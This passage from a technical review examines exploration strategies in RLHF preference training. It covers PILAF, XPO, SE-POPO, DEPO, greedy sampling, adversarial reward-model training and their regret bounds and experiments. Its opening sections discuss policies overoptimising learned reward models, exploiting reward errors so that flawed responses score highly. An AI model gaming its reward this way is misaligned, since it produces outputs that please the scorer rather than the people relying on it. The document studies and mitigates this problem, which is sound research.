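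A more recent experiment suggests that fresh labels may not prevent overoptimisation when the reward model learns only from scores. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the trusted judge. One reward model learned only from the judge's numerical scores. Each update restored its agreement with the judge on the policy's current stories, yet the policy overoptimised it within 200 steps in every round. A second reward model, trained on the same amount of data, also learned from the judge's written reasoning. Training against this model improved the policy as much as training directly on the judge's scores. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

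They also tried to choose more informative stories for the judge, in a version where the reward model received feedback through its prompt. Choosing the stories with the most variable scores, or those where the reward model and judge disagreed most, was no better than choosing at random. The candidates were about 100 of the policy's own samples, so this is evidence against selecting uncertain responses from those the policy usually produces, but not against looking for new kinds of responses.

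### Adding unusual responses to the training data

Bukharin and colleagues came closer to testing whether unusual responses help. They highly rewarded their adversarial policy for responses that the target model scored above the starting policy's average but the second model scored very low. They then kept only responses on which the two models' scores differed far more than usual. They used about 1,000 of these as the rejected responses in new training pairs, with above-average responses from the starting policy as the preferred ones.

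After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded against the new reward models. In training on real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models. When a gold reward model supplied the labels, the peak reward rose only slightly, and most of the benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. The whole procedure used three times the compute of ordinary RLHF.

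*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit for two Llama policies. With adversarially trained reward models, the policies drifted less from the reference policy, and a language-model judge preferred their answers.

These results support the idea that labels on overrated responses can prevent overoptimisation before the policy finds those responses. However, Bukharin and colleagues didn't collect labels for the new pairs. They assumed that the adversarial response was always worse, and human judges agreed in 79% to 100% of cases for the three public reward models under attack. The same assumption would harm exploration in general, because it would train the reward model to reject good geometric proofs that looked unfamiliar. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs also lowered the final policy's performance, and Bukharin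 and colleagues suspect overfitting to a narrow set of examples.

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) is a sampling method that changes the source of both responses and collects labels. It draws half the pairs from the current policy. In the other half, one response comes from a policy moved slightly further in the direction training has taken the model, and the other from a policy moved slightly back towards the reference model. At the paper's setting of $\beta=0.1$, each token's scores shift by only a tenth of the difference between the current and reference models, so the exploration is mild.

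In an iterative DPO experiment, *PILAF* reached a final true reward of $-9.80$ at a KL divergence of 25.0 nats from the reference policy, compared with $-10.16$ at 35.2 nats for on-policy pairs. Another experiment started both methods from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset. With on-policy pairs, this policy moved rapidly away from the reference while its reward gains shrank. With *PILAF*, the divergence fluctuated early on, but the policy ended with a higher reward and much less divergence than with on-policy pairs.

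The better result is consistent with less overoptimisation, but the experiment doesn't track the reward implied by the policy alongside the true reward. It could also come from more informative labels, without any change in how much the policy exploits reward errors.

There appears to be no direct test of whether exploratory pairs reduce overoptimisation. To run one, researchers would start two runs from the same policy, with the same trusted labeller and number of comparisons, and change only the source of the second response. They would then optimise a policy hard against each reward model and plot the learned and true rewards at matched KL divergences. Repeating the final reward fit with and without the bonus would separate the effect of the exploratory data from that of optimism in the deployed policy.

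## Which exploratory pairs improve the deployed policy

New labels can make a reward model more accurate without changing which policy developers deploy. A comparison improves the deployed policy only if it reduces uncertainty about a reward difference that the choice of policy depends on.

Under the linear reward model, this test has an exact form. Let $v$ be the difference between two candidate policies' average features. Developers can estimate both KL penalties from the models themselves, so the only unknown is the reward difference $w^\top v$, with uncertainty $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$. A label on a pair with feature difference $\Delta$ lowers the square of that uncertainty by

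$$\frac{(v^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta)^2}{1+\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}.$$

This reduction can be zero even for a very uncertain pair. Suppose two candidate policies differ only in how often their answers are correct. If nobody has ever compared a rhyming answer with a plain one, that pair has the highest possible uncertainty, but its label can't affect the choice between the policies. Further labels also make no difference once one candidate is ahead by far more than the remaining uncertainty.

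In practice, training with a KL penalty adjusts the probability of every response instead of choosing between two policies. Feng and colleagues calculate how the objective responds to small reward errors near the best policy. Their result amounts to

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

Reward errors matter here if they vary among the best policy's own responses. Suppose the best policy is right 99% of the time and the length of its answers has a standard deviation of 1. At $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.1 in the reward weight for length lowers the objective by 0.05, while the same error in the weight for correctness lowers it by only 0.0005. At that stage, more comparisons between right and wrong answers would barely improve the policy.

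The formula holds only for small errors. If the reward model overrates a rare kind of response by several points, as in the invented-citation example, training makes that kind of response common. Comparisons that expose the error then improve the policy far more than the formula implies.

### What the comparisons must cover

Xiong and colleagues turn the test into a coverage condition. Write

$$v^*=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\bar\phi(x,\pi^*)-\bar\phi(x,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

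for the difference in average features between the best policy and the reference policy. The comparisons must make $\|v^*\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ small, and they can leave other directions uncertain. Suppose the best policy is right 30 percentage points more often than the reference and writes answers of the same length. After 99 comparisons that differ only in length, the uncertainty about $v^*$ is still 0.3. After 99 that differ only in correctness, it is 0.03.

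Training on a dataset that fails the condition can still be safe. If training is pessimistic and measures uncertainty relative to the reference policy, Xiong and colleagues' bound implies that the trained policy is at least as good as the reference, however poor the data are. But the bound doesn't guarantee improvement in directions the data don't cover.

Their first online theorem concerns pairs of one response from the current policy and one from the reference. It requires a starting dataset that already covers $v^*$ reasonably well and is about as large as the data still to come. They consider this realistic, since the LLaMA 2 team collected almost as many comparisons as it started with. With high probability, at least one round then produces a policy whose shortfall is at most of order

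$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\gamma^2 m}}+b\,\|v^*\|_{\Sigma_{\mathrm{all}}^{-1}},$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs per round, $\Sigma_{\mathrm{all}}$ includes the old and new comparisons, and $\gamma$ is a constant explained below.

The new pairs help because the average feature difference within a pair gets close to $v^*$ as the current policy gets close to the best one. After $n$ such pairs, $\Sigma_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains roughly $n\,v^*v^{*\top}$ or more, so the uncertainty about $v^*$ is at most about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.01 with 10,000 pairs. This argument works only once the starting dataset has produced a good current policy.

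Their second theorem removes the need for that dataset by drawing the second response from the enhancer. It uses $m=d/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ pairs per round and $T$ rounds, where $T\ge d\log T$, to bring the main agent from at least one round within $\varepsilon$ of the best value. With $d=4{,}096$ features, that is about 44,000 rounds, which would take more than 800 years at one round a week.

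The constant $\gamma$ is the slope of the sigmoid at a gap of $B$, where $B$ limits the size of the reward weights. The number of comparisons grows with $1/\gamma^2$, which is about 26 for $B=1$ and 22,600 for $B=5$. It grows because a comparison with a nearly certain outcome reveals little about the size of the reward gap. This growth appears in many guarantees for online preference training, and several methods below try to avoid it.

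### How an off-support pair can inform an ordinary choice

An exploratory pair can improve the deployed policy even if that policy never gives either response. The linear model makes this possible because every comparison provides information about the same weights. Zhang and colleagues, whose DEPO method uses this property, prove that with high probability

$$\big|\text{true gap}-\text{estimated gap}\big|\le b_t\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}\Delta}$$

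for every prompt and every pair of responses at once. Labels on one set of pairs therefore limit the errors on all others, including pairs for prompts that nobody has labelled.

Suppose the current policy writes algebraic answers that differ in completeness by 0.5 on some scale, while two geometric proofs that it would almost never write differ by 3 and have a reward gap of 2. If only completeness varies within each pair, ten labels on the proofs give an estimate of the reward gap between the algebraic answers with a standard error of 0.16, compared with 0.64 for ten labels on the algebraic answers themselves. Training can then use the more precise estimate of completeness's weight to favour complete algebraic answers, and the deployed policy needn't write geometry.

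This transfer does not occur if every response has its own independent reward. In the linear model, each response then has a separate feature, so $\Delta$ is $+1$ for one response, $-1$ for the other and 0 elsewhere. Comparing two geometric proofs therefore does not change the uncertainty about the reward gap between two algebraic answers.

In that case, an off-support response can help in only two ways. It may be good enough to belong in the final policy, or it may link two other responses that labellers compare with it. Linking responses this way is inefficient, though. If A, B and the linking response C are equally good, two labels comparing A directly with B provide four times as much information about the gap between them as one label comparing A with C and one comparing B with C. Connecting 1,000 independent responses takes at least 999 comparisons, and each new prompt needs its own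 set.

Language models fall between these two cases. DEPO's guarantee assumes that the features are known and that the true reward is exactly linear in them. When the reward isn't linear, transfer can also spread errors, as it did when the straight-line reward model ranked answers with four worked examples. Completeness, for example, might matter much more in a geometric proof than in an algebraic answer.

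### Comparing the wrong responses

Choosing uncertain responses doesn't ensure that labellers compare them with a useful alternative. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove this with two small examples, each with a fixed prompt and three responses whose rewards are independent. Li and Yan measure performance by *regret*, which adds up how far each round's policy falls short of the best value of $J$.

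In the first example, response A has a true reward of 1 and responses B and C have 0. The reference and starting policies give each response a probability of one third, and the anchor policy gives A more than half. Li and Yan analyse VPO, which samples both responses from its optimistic policy. Write $R$ for the largest reward that the reward model can assign, with $R/\beta\ge3$. The failure unfolds as follows:

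1. The first pair leaves out A with probability 4/9. The label then concerns only B and C, or one of them against itself.
2. The bonus measures rewards relative to the anchor, which mostly gives A. With no label to limit A's reward, the bonus is largest when A's reward is 0 and the higher of the other two is $R$.
3. The next policy therefore gives A with a probability of at most $1/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, and the next pair almost certainly compares B and C again.

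The labels only reduce uncertainty about how B and C compare with each other, so the fitted rewards of B and C relative to A remain uncertain. With probability at least $4/(9e)$, or about 16%, the shortfall is at least 1/2 in every round after the first until round $\tfrac12e^{R/\beta}$. For $R=1$, that is about 11,000 rounds at $\beta=0.1$ and 243 million at $\beta=0.05$.

The reference policy gave the best response a third of the time, so the bonus itself made that response rare. The proof applies to any positive bonus weight because it assumes that each round finds the exact optimum. A few gradient steps with a weight as small as $10^{-5}$ wouldn't push an unlabelled reward to its limit, so the example is better evidence against the algorithm as stated than against its language-model implementation.

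Drawing the second response from the anchor makes the labels measure the same differences as the bonus, but this repair can fail when the anchor is a fixed, poor reference policy, as Li and Yan's second example shows. Response D has a true reward of 0, E has the maximum reward, $R$, and F has a reward of $R-2$. The reference policy gives D with probability $1-2/M$ and E and F with probability $1/M$ each, so good responses are rare when $M$ is large.

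Nearly every comparison is now between D and one of the good responses. If $R=10$, E beats D 99.995% of the time and F beats D 99.966% of the time. Telling these rates apart would take roughly 17,000 labels for each response. If E and F were compared directly ten times, E would have a 99.6% chance of winning more than half.

For $\beta\le1$ and $4\le M\le e^{R/\beta}$, Li and Yan prove that with probability at least 1/64 the opponent is always D and never wins during the first $\min\{M,\tfrac12e^{R}\}$ rounds. The optimistic fit then assigns E and F the same maximum reward, and the policy chooses them equally often. The stated bound on the shortfall is only 0.01 per round because it must hold for every $\beta$ up to 1. At $\beta=0.1$ and $R=10$, the actual shortfall is about 0.93.

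Li and Yan treat XPO and SELM as instances of this scheme, although neither method used a fixed reference policy as the opponent in its language-model experiments.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* gives some support to the concern about weak opponents. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with iterative DPO, using either two responses from the latest policy or one from the latest policy and one from the initial model. After the third round, the trained model beat the initial one 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the latest policy and 89.4% when one came from the initial model. After the second round, the average rewards were $-3.35$ and $-4.09$, respectively.

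As printed, the third-round rewards favor pairs that include the initial model, at $-0.02$ compared with $-2.63$ for pairs from the latest policy. The two values are probably swapped, because the paper's text describes the opposite result and its main DPO run with ordinary pairs also reached $-0.02$.

### Pairing the newest policy with the previous one

Li and Yan propose an opponent that improves during training. In round $t$, one response comes from the newest policy $\pi_t$ and the other from its predecessor $\pi_{t-1}$. The next fit uses $\pi_t$ as its anchor, so the bonus favours responses whose rewards are uncertain relative to those of $\pi_t$'s responses. The following round measures this difference in reward by comparing the resulting policy with $\pi_t$.

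In the first example, suppose the policy has settled on B. The bonus can now grow only if some other response might be better than B. Once labels have limited the gap between B and C, only A might still be better, so the next round compares A with B. In the second example, D soon stops being the opponent, so labellers start to compare E with F.

The regret bound relies on an assumption about the reference policy. If people strongly prefer one response to another, the reference policy must give the preferred one at least $1/M$ times as often as the other. Up to a constant that depends on how "strongly" is defined, the regret after $T$ rounds is then at most of order

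$$M^\beta\,T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

times a polynomial in the number of responses, $R$ and $\log T$. At $\beta=0.1$, a reference policy with $M$ equal to one million contributes a factor of only 4. The exponent of $T$ is 0.52 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.67 at $\beta=1$, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero, though more slowly with a heavier penalty. Li and Yan conjecture that a slower rate is the unavoidable price of removing the exponential factors.

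The guarantee covers only problems with finitely many responses and no prompts, and it is weak even for those. With $A$ responses and no KL penalty, the bound contains the term $A^2R\sqrt T$, while the regret can never exceed $RT$. For 1,000 responses, the bound is therefore uninformative until $T$ exceeds $10^{12}$. Without shared features, the algorithm has to learn about each response separately.

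Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, prove a stronger bound for the same pairing of $\pi_t$ with $\pi_{t-1}$. Their bound allows for prompts and depends on how many independent ways the candidate reward models can differ, instead of on the number of responses. Regret grows only with powers of $\log T$. The bound requires a finite set of candidate reward models that includes the true one, and rewards between 0 and 1. Limiting the rewards to this range rules out the nearly certain comparisons that caused trouble in the second example. The algorithm also has to solve for the uncertainty in every round, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge can require a lot of computation.

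SE-POPO, the algorithm in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, changes the opponent less often, keeping it fixed for an interval and then replacing it with the policy produced in that interval. Comparisons with even a poor opponent can reveal a response that clearly beats it, so each interval improves the opponent by a roughly constant amount. After a number of intervals roughly equal to the range of rewards, the opponent is good enough for its comparisons with the best responses to be informative.

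This removes the exponential dependence on the reward range, but the number of samples still grows with the seventh power of that range, which is 10 million for a range of 10. The theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, which differs from the linear reward assumed elsewhere.

### Matching the training gradient to the true objective

PILAF, the sampling method of Feng and colleagues, is based on how labels change the policy during training. For pairs that the policy produces equally often, an error of 0.2 in the reward gap matters equally to the true objective whether the gap is 0 or 3. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on errors in preference probability, so it is less sensitive to the same error when the gap is wide. Raising the gap from 0 to 0.2 changes the probability by 5.0 percentage points, while raising it from 3 to 3.2 changes it by only 0.8.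 With on-policy pairs, training therefore does too little to correct errors in wide gaps.

PILAF compensates by collecting more pairs with wide predicted gaps. With $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the reward implied by the current policy, it defines two tilted policies,

$$\pi^+(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}}{Z^+(x)},\qquad \pi^-(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)}}{Z^-(x)},$$

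where $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ make the probabilities sum to one. With probability $Z^+Z^-/(1+Z^+Z^-)$, one response comes from $\pi^+$ and the other from $\pi^-$. Otherwise, both come from $\pi$.

Let $g=r(x,y)-r(x,y')$ be the predicted gap. Averaged over the two possible orders, the pair appears with probability

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi(y'\mid x)}{2(1+Z^+Z^-)}\,\big(2+e^{g}+e^{-g}\big)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi(y'\mid x)}{2(1+Z^+Z^-)}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma'(g)}.$$

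Here $\sigma'(g)=\sigma(g)\sigma(-g)$ is the slope of the sigmoid. The ratio of pairs with a predicted gap of 3 to pairs with a gap of 0 is 5.5 times what it is under on-policy sampling.

The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss contains the error in the predicted probability, $\sigma(g^*)-\sigma(g)$, where $g^*$ is the true gap. Multiplying it by the extra frequency gives

$$\frac{\sigma(g^*)-\sigma(g)}{\sigma'(g)}\approx g^*-g.$$

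The gradient of the true objective is an average of exactly this kind:

$$\nabla J(\pi)=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x;\;y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(g^*-g)\,\nabla g\big].$$

If each prompt is weighted to remove the factor $1+Z^+Z^-$, a gradient step that fits the labels therefore moves the policy in the direction that increases its true value fastest, up to an error that grows with $(g^*-g)^2$. That error can be large. For example, if the predicted gap is 2 and the true gap is 6, the ratio above is 1.1 instead of 4. The bound on the error also grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

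For language models, Feng and colleagues replace $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ with 1, which gives the half-and-half mixture described earlier. In the tilted half, $\pi^+$ scores the next token with $(1+\beta)h-\beta h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi^-$ with $(1-\beta)h+\beta h_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where $h$ and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the current and reference models' scores before the softmax. A tilted response requires running both models, so the average compute needed to generate a pair rises by half, but the number of labels per pair stays the same.

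PILAF improves the choice of plausible responses for labellers to compare, but its tilt can do little to find good new ones. In the first round, the current and reference policies are identical, so every pair is on-policy. At $\beta=0.1$, if training has already made a response 100 times more likely, the tilt makes it only about 1.6 times more likely again. A good geometric proof that neither model writes would still not be sampled.

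Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 161,000 prompts and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to label the pairs. The table gives the final true value $J$ at $\beta=0.1$. In iterative DPO, the policy generates a full set of new pairs for labelling at the start of each round, while in online DPO it generates new pairs at every training step. All methods shared the same first round of iterative DPO.

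| Source of the pairs | Iterative DPO | Online DPO | Online DPO from an overfitted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | $-13.68$ | $-7.11$ | $-7.93$ |
| Best and worst of 8 by implied reward | $-13.37$ | $-6.77$ | $-7.28$ |
| Current and reference policy, with XPO's bonus | $-12.80$ | $-8.07$ | $-7.82$ |
| PILAF | $-12.30$ | $-6.42$ | $-6.19$ |

PILAF has the highest value in every column. In ordinary online DPO, its reward was almost the same as with on-policy pairs ($-4.88$ against $-4.96$), and most of the gain came from a lower KL divergence (15.4 nats against 21.5). The paper reports $-8.96$ for the third method in online DPO, but its own reward and KL figures give $-8.07$. The tables give one figure per method and no spread across runs.

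Feng and colleagues report that PILAF reduces annotation and computing costs by over 40% in iterative DPO. They base this on the training curve, where PILAF reached the other methods' final reward about halfway through, with around 40% less training time. This clearly saves training steps, though generation takes more compute. The saving in labels is less certain because, in this setting, labelling finishes before the round's training begins. Training then passes over the data twice, so a run that stops halfway has already used about every label once. To measure the annotation saving, Feng and colleagues would have to give PILAF 40% fewer labelled pairs and check that it still matched the baselines.

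Wu and colleagues extend PILAF to penalties other than KL. Their sampling rule favours responses whose probabilities are most sensitive to reward errors. When the penalty adds a $\chi^2$ term to KL, a response's probability becomes less sensitive to these errors once training has raised it a lot. Under this penalty, a response that training has made 100 times more likely has a base sampling weight only 1.5 times that of an unchanged response with the same reference probability. In a simulation with ten possible responses and 25 features, this method outperformed their optimistic algorithm.

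### Which policy each method returns

The policy that collects the data need not be the one that developers keep. The table lists the policy that each stated algorithm returns.

| Method | Source of the two responses | Policy returned |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Main agent, and enhancer or reference policy | The best main agent from any round, chosen on a validation set |
| Li and Yan | Newest policy and its predecessor | All the policies from all rounds |
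| SE-POPO | Current policy and an opponent fixed for each interval | A uniform mixture of the last interval's policies |
| DEPO | Current policy and a sampler refreshed at intervals | The last trained policy |
| PILAF | Current policy, or its two tilted versions | The DPO-trained policy, without the tilt |

Xiong et al. and Feng et al. separate the two roles most clearly, since they never deploy the enhancer or the tilted policies. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a similar division for online training. It uses a model of reward uncertainty to guide which responses are labeled, and point estimates from a separate reward model to train the policy.

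Li and Yan's policies are all optimistic, so the policy that explores is also the one being evaluated. Their regret bound limits the average shortfall over all rounds, so a policy chosen at random from those rounds has a small expected shortfall, but the bound doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good. Developers who want a single model could use a validation set to choose one, as Xiong and colleagues do. This selection step is essential because their theorem also guarantees only that some round produces a good policy.

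SE-POPO's mixture is better suited to a proof than to deployment. Each interval restarts from the reference policy, so with three rounds per interval, a third of the mixture's answers would come from the same policy that training was supposed to improve. The language-model experiments instead evaluate each round's policy separately.

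## Whether deliberate exploration beats sampling from the current policy

Deliberate exploration always adds work, such as training a second policy, maintaining an uncertainty estimate or tuning a bonus weight. Sampling both responses from the current policy avoids this work. Recent proofs suggest that this sampling is enough when the KL penalty is strong, while others show that it can fail badly when the penalty is weak.

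### Why ordinary sampling can be enough

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study greedy sampling, in which the learner does not deliberately explore. In each round, the learner fits the reward model without an exploration bonus, computes the best policy for that reward, and draws the first response from this policy. The second response comes from the reference policy, so the pairs are not strictly on-policy, but nothing in the procedure favours uncertain responses. Wu and colleagues prove that the learner's regret, the total shortfall over all rounds, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$.

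The proof starts from the closed form for the best policy, which multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides it by $Z(x)$. If all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, both of these factors lie between 1 and $e^{R/\beta}$. Every policy that could be optimal therefore satisfies

$$e^{-R/\beta}\le\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le e^{R/\beta}.$$

Without the penalty, the best policy could put all its probability on a single response, and this ratio would have no limit.

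The penalty also makes small reward errors cheap. Wu and colleagues use the inequality

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\tilde\pi}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big],$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy for some reward function between the learned one and the true one. After $t$ comparisons the error is typically of order $1/\sqrt t$, so its square is of order $1/t$. Over a million rounds, $1/t$ adds up to about 14. Without the penalty, the shortfall can be proportional to the error itself, and $1/\sqrt t$ adds up to about 2,000.

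The average in this inequality is over $\tilde\pi$, a policy that nobody has sampled from. An optimistic algorithm would use its bonus to make sure that the labels cover such policies. Greedy sampling relies on the limited ratio instead. The policies that produced the data and $\tilde\pi$ all stay within a fixed ratio of the reference policy, so the error on $\tilde\pi$'s responses can exceed the error on the labelled ones only by a fixed factor. For rewards between 0 and 1, the result is

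$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\big(e^{1/\beta}\,d\,\log(NT/\delta)\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidate reward models, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The eluder dimension $d$ measures how unpredictable new pairs can still be to a learner that has seen all the earlier ones.

The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. The shortfall in a single round can't exceed 2, so even if the other factors multiplied to only 10, the bound would be uninformative until about round 110,000 at $\beta=0.1$. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that optimistic algorithms avoid this factor but require solving a computationally demanding optimisation problem. They leave open whether the factor is unavoidable for greedy sampling.

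Their simulations use $\beta=1$, six possible responses and five features. Greedy sampling and optimistic sampling at two strengths converged at similar rates, though greedy sampling had slightly higher total regret. However, with rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the simulations cover the case where exploration helps least.

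### Regret measured on the top-ranked response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, obtains a stronger result by measuring something else. The regret in Wu and colleagues' theorem compares whole policies, and for a policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal for the fitted reward it equals

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\big].$$

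This is zero only when every response has exactly the right probability. Kang instead measures how much less true reward the fitted reward model's top-ranked response has than the best response, and calls this temperature-zero regret. It is zero whenever the reward model ranks the best response first, even if the rest of its scores are wrong.

By this measure, the total regret of greedy online training stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts. The proof assumes that every candidate reward model has a unique best response to almost every prompt, ahead of all others by some minimum margin. If the set of candidates is also compact, a reward model that ranks the wrong response highest must predict the labels worse by at least a fixed amount. The probability that such a model fits the labels best therefore falls exponentially with the number of labels. If it falls by 1% per round,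 for example, the expected number of rounds with the wrong response ranked highest is about 100 in total.

In Kang's version of greedy training, the current policy produces all the responses in a comparison, so the result covers on-policy pairs. But the fixed limit can be very large. If the best response has a probability of one in a million, only about two pairs in a million contain it. A reward model that scores only this response too low predicts the labels almost as well as the true reward model, so ruling it out takes a correspondingly large number of labels.

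Temperature-zero regret also assumes that developers can find the response the reward model scores highest among all possible responses. In practice, they draw a limited number of samples from the policy and keep the highest-scoring one. A reward model could correctly rank a geometric proof first, and so have zero regret by Kang's measure, even if the policy never produces one.

### How ordinary sampling can fail

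Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail even with only two possible responses. Response A has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of $\varepsilon=e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, while B has a reward of 1/2 and the remaining probability. The learner chooses between the reference policy and the optimal policy. At $\beta=0.01$, the reference policy produces A about four times in a million, and the optimal policy produces it almost always.

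The learner starts with the reference policy, so nearly every pair consists of B twice. Labels on such pairs carry no information (see the background section), so the two candidates stay tied. After 134,000 rounds, the chance that no pair has contained A is still at least about 37%. At this value of $\beta$, the shortfall in each of those rounds is about 0.375.

The proof allows the learner to break the tie in favour of the reference policy. This reasonably describes gradient training, because a comparison between two identical responses has a gradient of zero and leaves the policy unchanged. A learner that broke ties at random would soon try the other candidate.

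XPO's bonus breaks the tie by lowering the probability of the reference policy's responses, here B, so the learner switches to the policy that gives A. The next pairs compare A with B, and A wins 62% of the time. About 150 such labels are enough to distinguish that rate from 50% fairly reliably.

The same example partly answers the question Wu and colleagues leave open. Their greedy learner also starts from the reference policy and draws its second response from it, so it gets stuck in the same way if ties go to the reference policy. Its regret can therefore grow exponentially in $1/\beta$, although the exponent is $1/(8\beta)$ in the example and $1/\beta$ in the upper bound.

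XPO's guarantee replaces the ratio to the reference policy with *coverability*:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\inf_{\mu}\;\sup_{\pi,\,x,\,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

Coverability depends on how well the best possible data distribution $\mu$ could cover all the candidate policies at once. For a single prompt, it equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any candidate gives that response. If a thousand candidates each always give a different answer, coverability is 1,000. In the two-response example it is at most 2, whereas the ratio of the optimal policy's probability of A to the reference policy's is about 270,000 at $\beta=0.01$.

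With high probability, the best policy XPO produces in $T$ rounds has a shortfall of at most order

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $V$ limits the size of the rewards that these policies imply. No factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ appears. For language models, the guarantee is useful only if coverability is far smaller than the number of possible responses, which requires the candidate policies to overlap heavily. Xie and colleagues expect this when policies are strongly correlated, but they don't estimate coverability for a real model.

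### A second exponential, in the reward range

XPO's bound still contains $e^{2R}$. The required number of comparisons grows with the square of that factor, $e^{4R}$, which is about 3,000 for a reward range of 2 and 485 million for a range of 5. The factor comes from the nearly certain comparisons with weak opponents described in the previous section, not from rare responses.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* removes the exponential by measuring progress in win probability. SE-POPO's bonus favours reward models under which some policy would beat the current opponent more often, and the opponent improves from one interval to the next. For responses at most one reward point better than the opponent, a lemma bounds the shortfall in reward by $20R$ times the shortfall in win probability. If the reward range $R$ is 10, falling one percentage point short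 of the best response's win rate then means falling at most 2 points short of its reward.

SE-POPO's guarantee is polynomial in the reward range. It requires $\beta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$, so it applies when the penalty is weak, which is when greedy sampling performs worst.

The language-model results are much less dramatic than the change from an exponential to a polynomial. All three methods in the table trained Llama-3-8B-SFT for three rounds on the same prompts.

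| Method | Win rate, prompts like those in training | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.37% | 91.30% | 36.10% | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.01% | 91.80% | 38.23% | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33% | 92.42% | 40.12% | 2,358 |

The reward model that labelled the training pairs also scored the first two columns, and a different judge scored the third. The paper considers the same-judge tests more realistic because the people whose preferences shape a model would normally also evaluate it. On those tests, SE-POPO beats ordinary DPO by about one point. Its answers are also slightly longer, probably because lowering the log-probability of sampled responses encourages longer ones. SE-POPO's gains are similar in size to those of the General Exploratory Bonus.

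### When the penalty is strong or weak

The proofs for and against ordinary sampling are consistent once the comparison includes the penalty. The table assumes a reward range of 1, and its last column shows the lowest probability a response can have under the reference policy if the best policy gives it 10% of the time.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Largest possible ratio to the reference policy | Lowest possible reference probability |
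|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 in 27 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 1 in 4.9 billion |
| 0.01 | $2.7\times10^{43}$ | 1 in $2.7\times10^{44}$ |

At $\beta=1$, 100 ordinary samples have a 98% chance of containing such a response even in the worst case, so an exploring policy has little left to find. At $\beta=0.1$, 10,000 pairs from the reference policy could have only a 9% chance of containing one. Doubling the reward range has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Several experiments in earlier sections used $\beta=0.1$, and reward models often separate responses by several points, so greedy sampling's guarantee is weak for typical settings.

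But the ratio limit describes the worst case, and a large ratio doesn't have to mean that training found an unusual response. If every token of a 500-token answer becomes 5% more likely, the exact text becomes about 40 billion times more likely, even though the answer may be ordinary. That is close to the ratio of more than $e^{25}$ from the Claude project. The relevant measure for exploration is how rarely the reference policy gives any answer of that kind.

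Whether deliberate exploration beats sampling also depends on the steps between the starting policy and the best one. In Xie and colleagues' example there are no intermediate steps between A and B, so the learner has to find A by chance. But a language model may reach a short geometric proof through a series of smaller changes, each common enough for ordinary sampling to find and for labellers to reward. The theoretical proofs don't establish how often such intermediate steps exist in real training.

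### Choosing the pair after ordinary sampling

A third option is to sample from the current policy but choose deliberately which of its responses people compare. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study from March 2026, reports the largest savings in labels from this approach.

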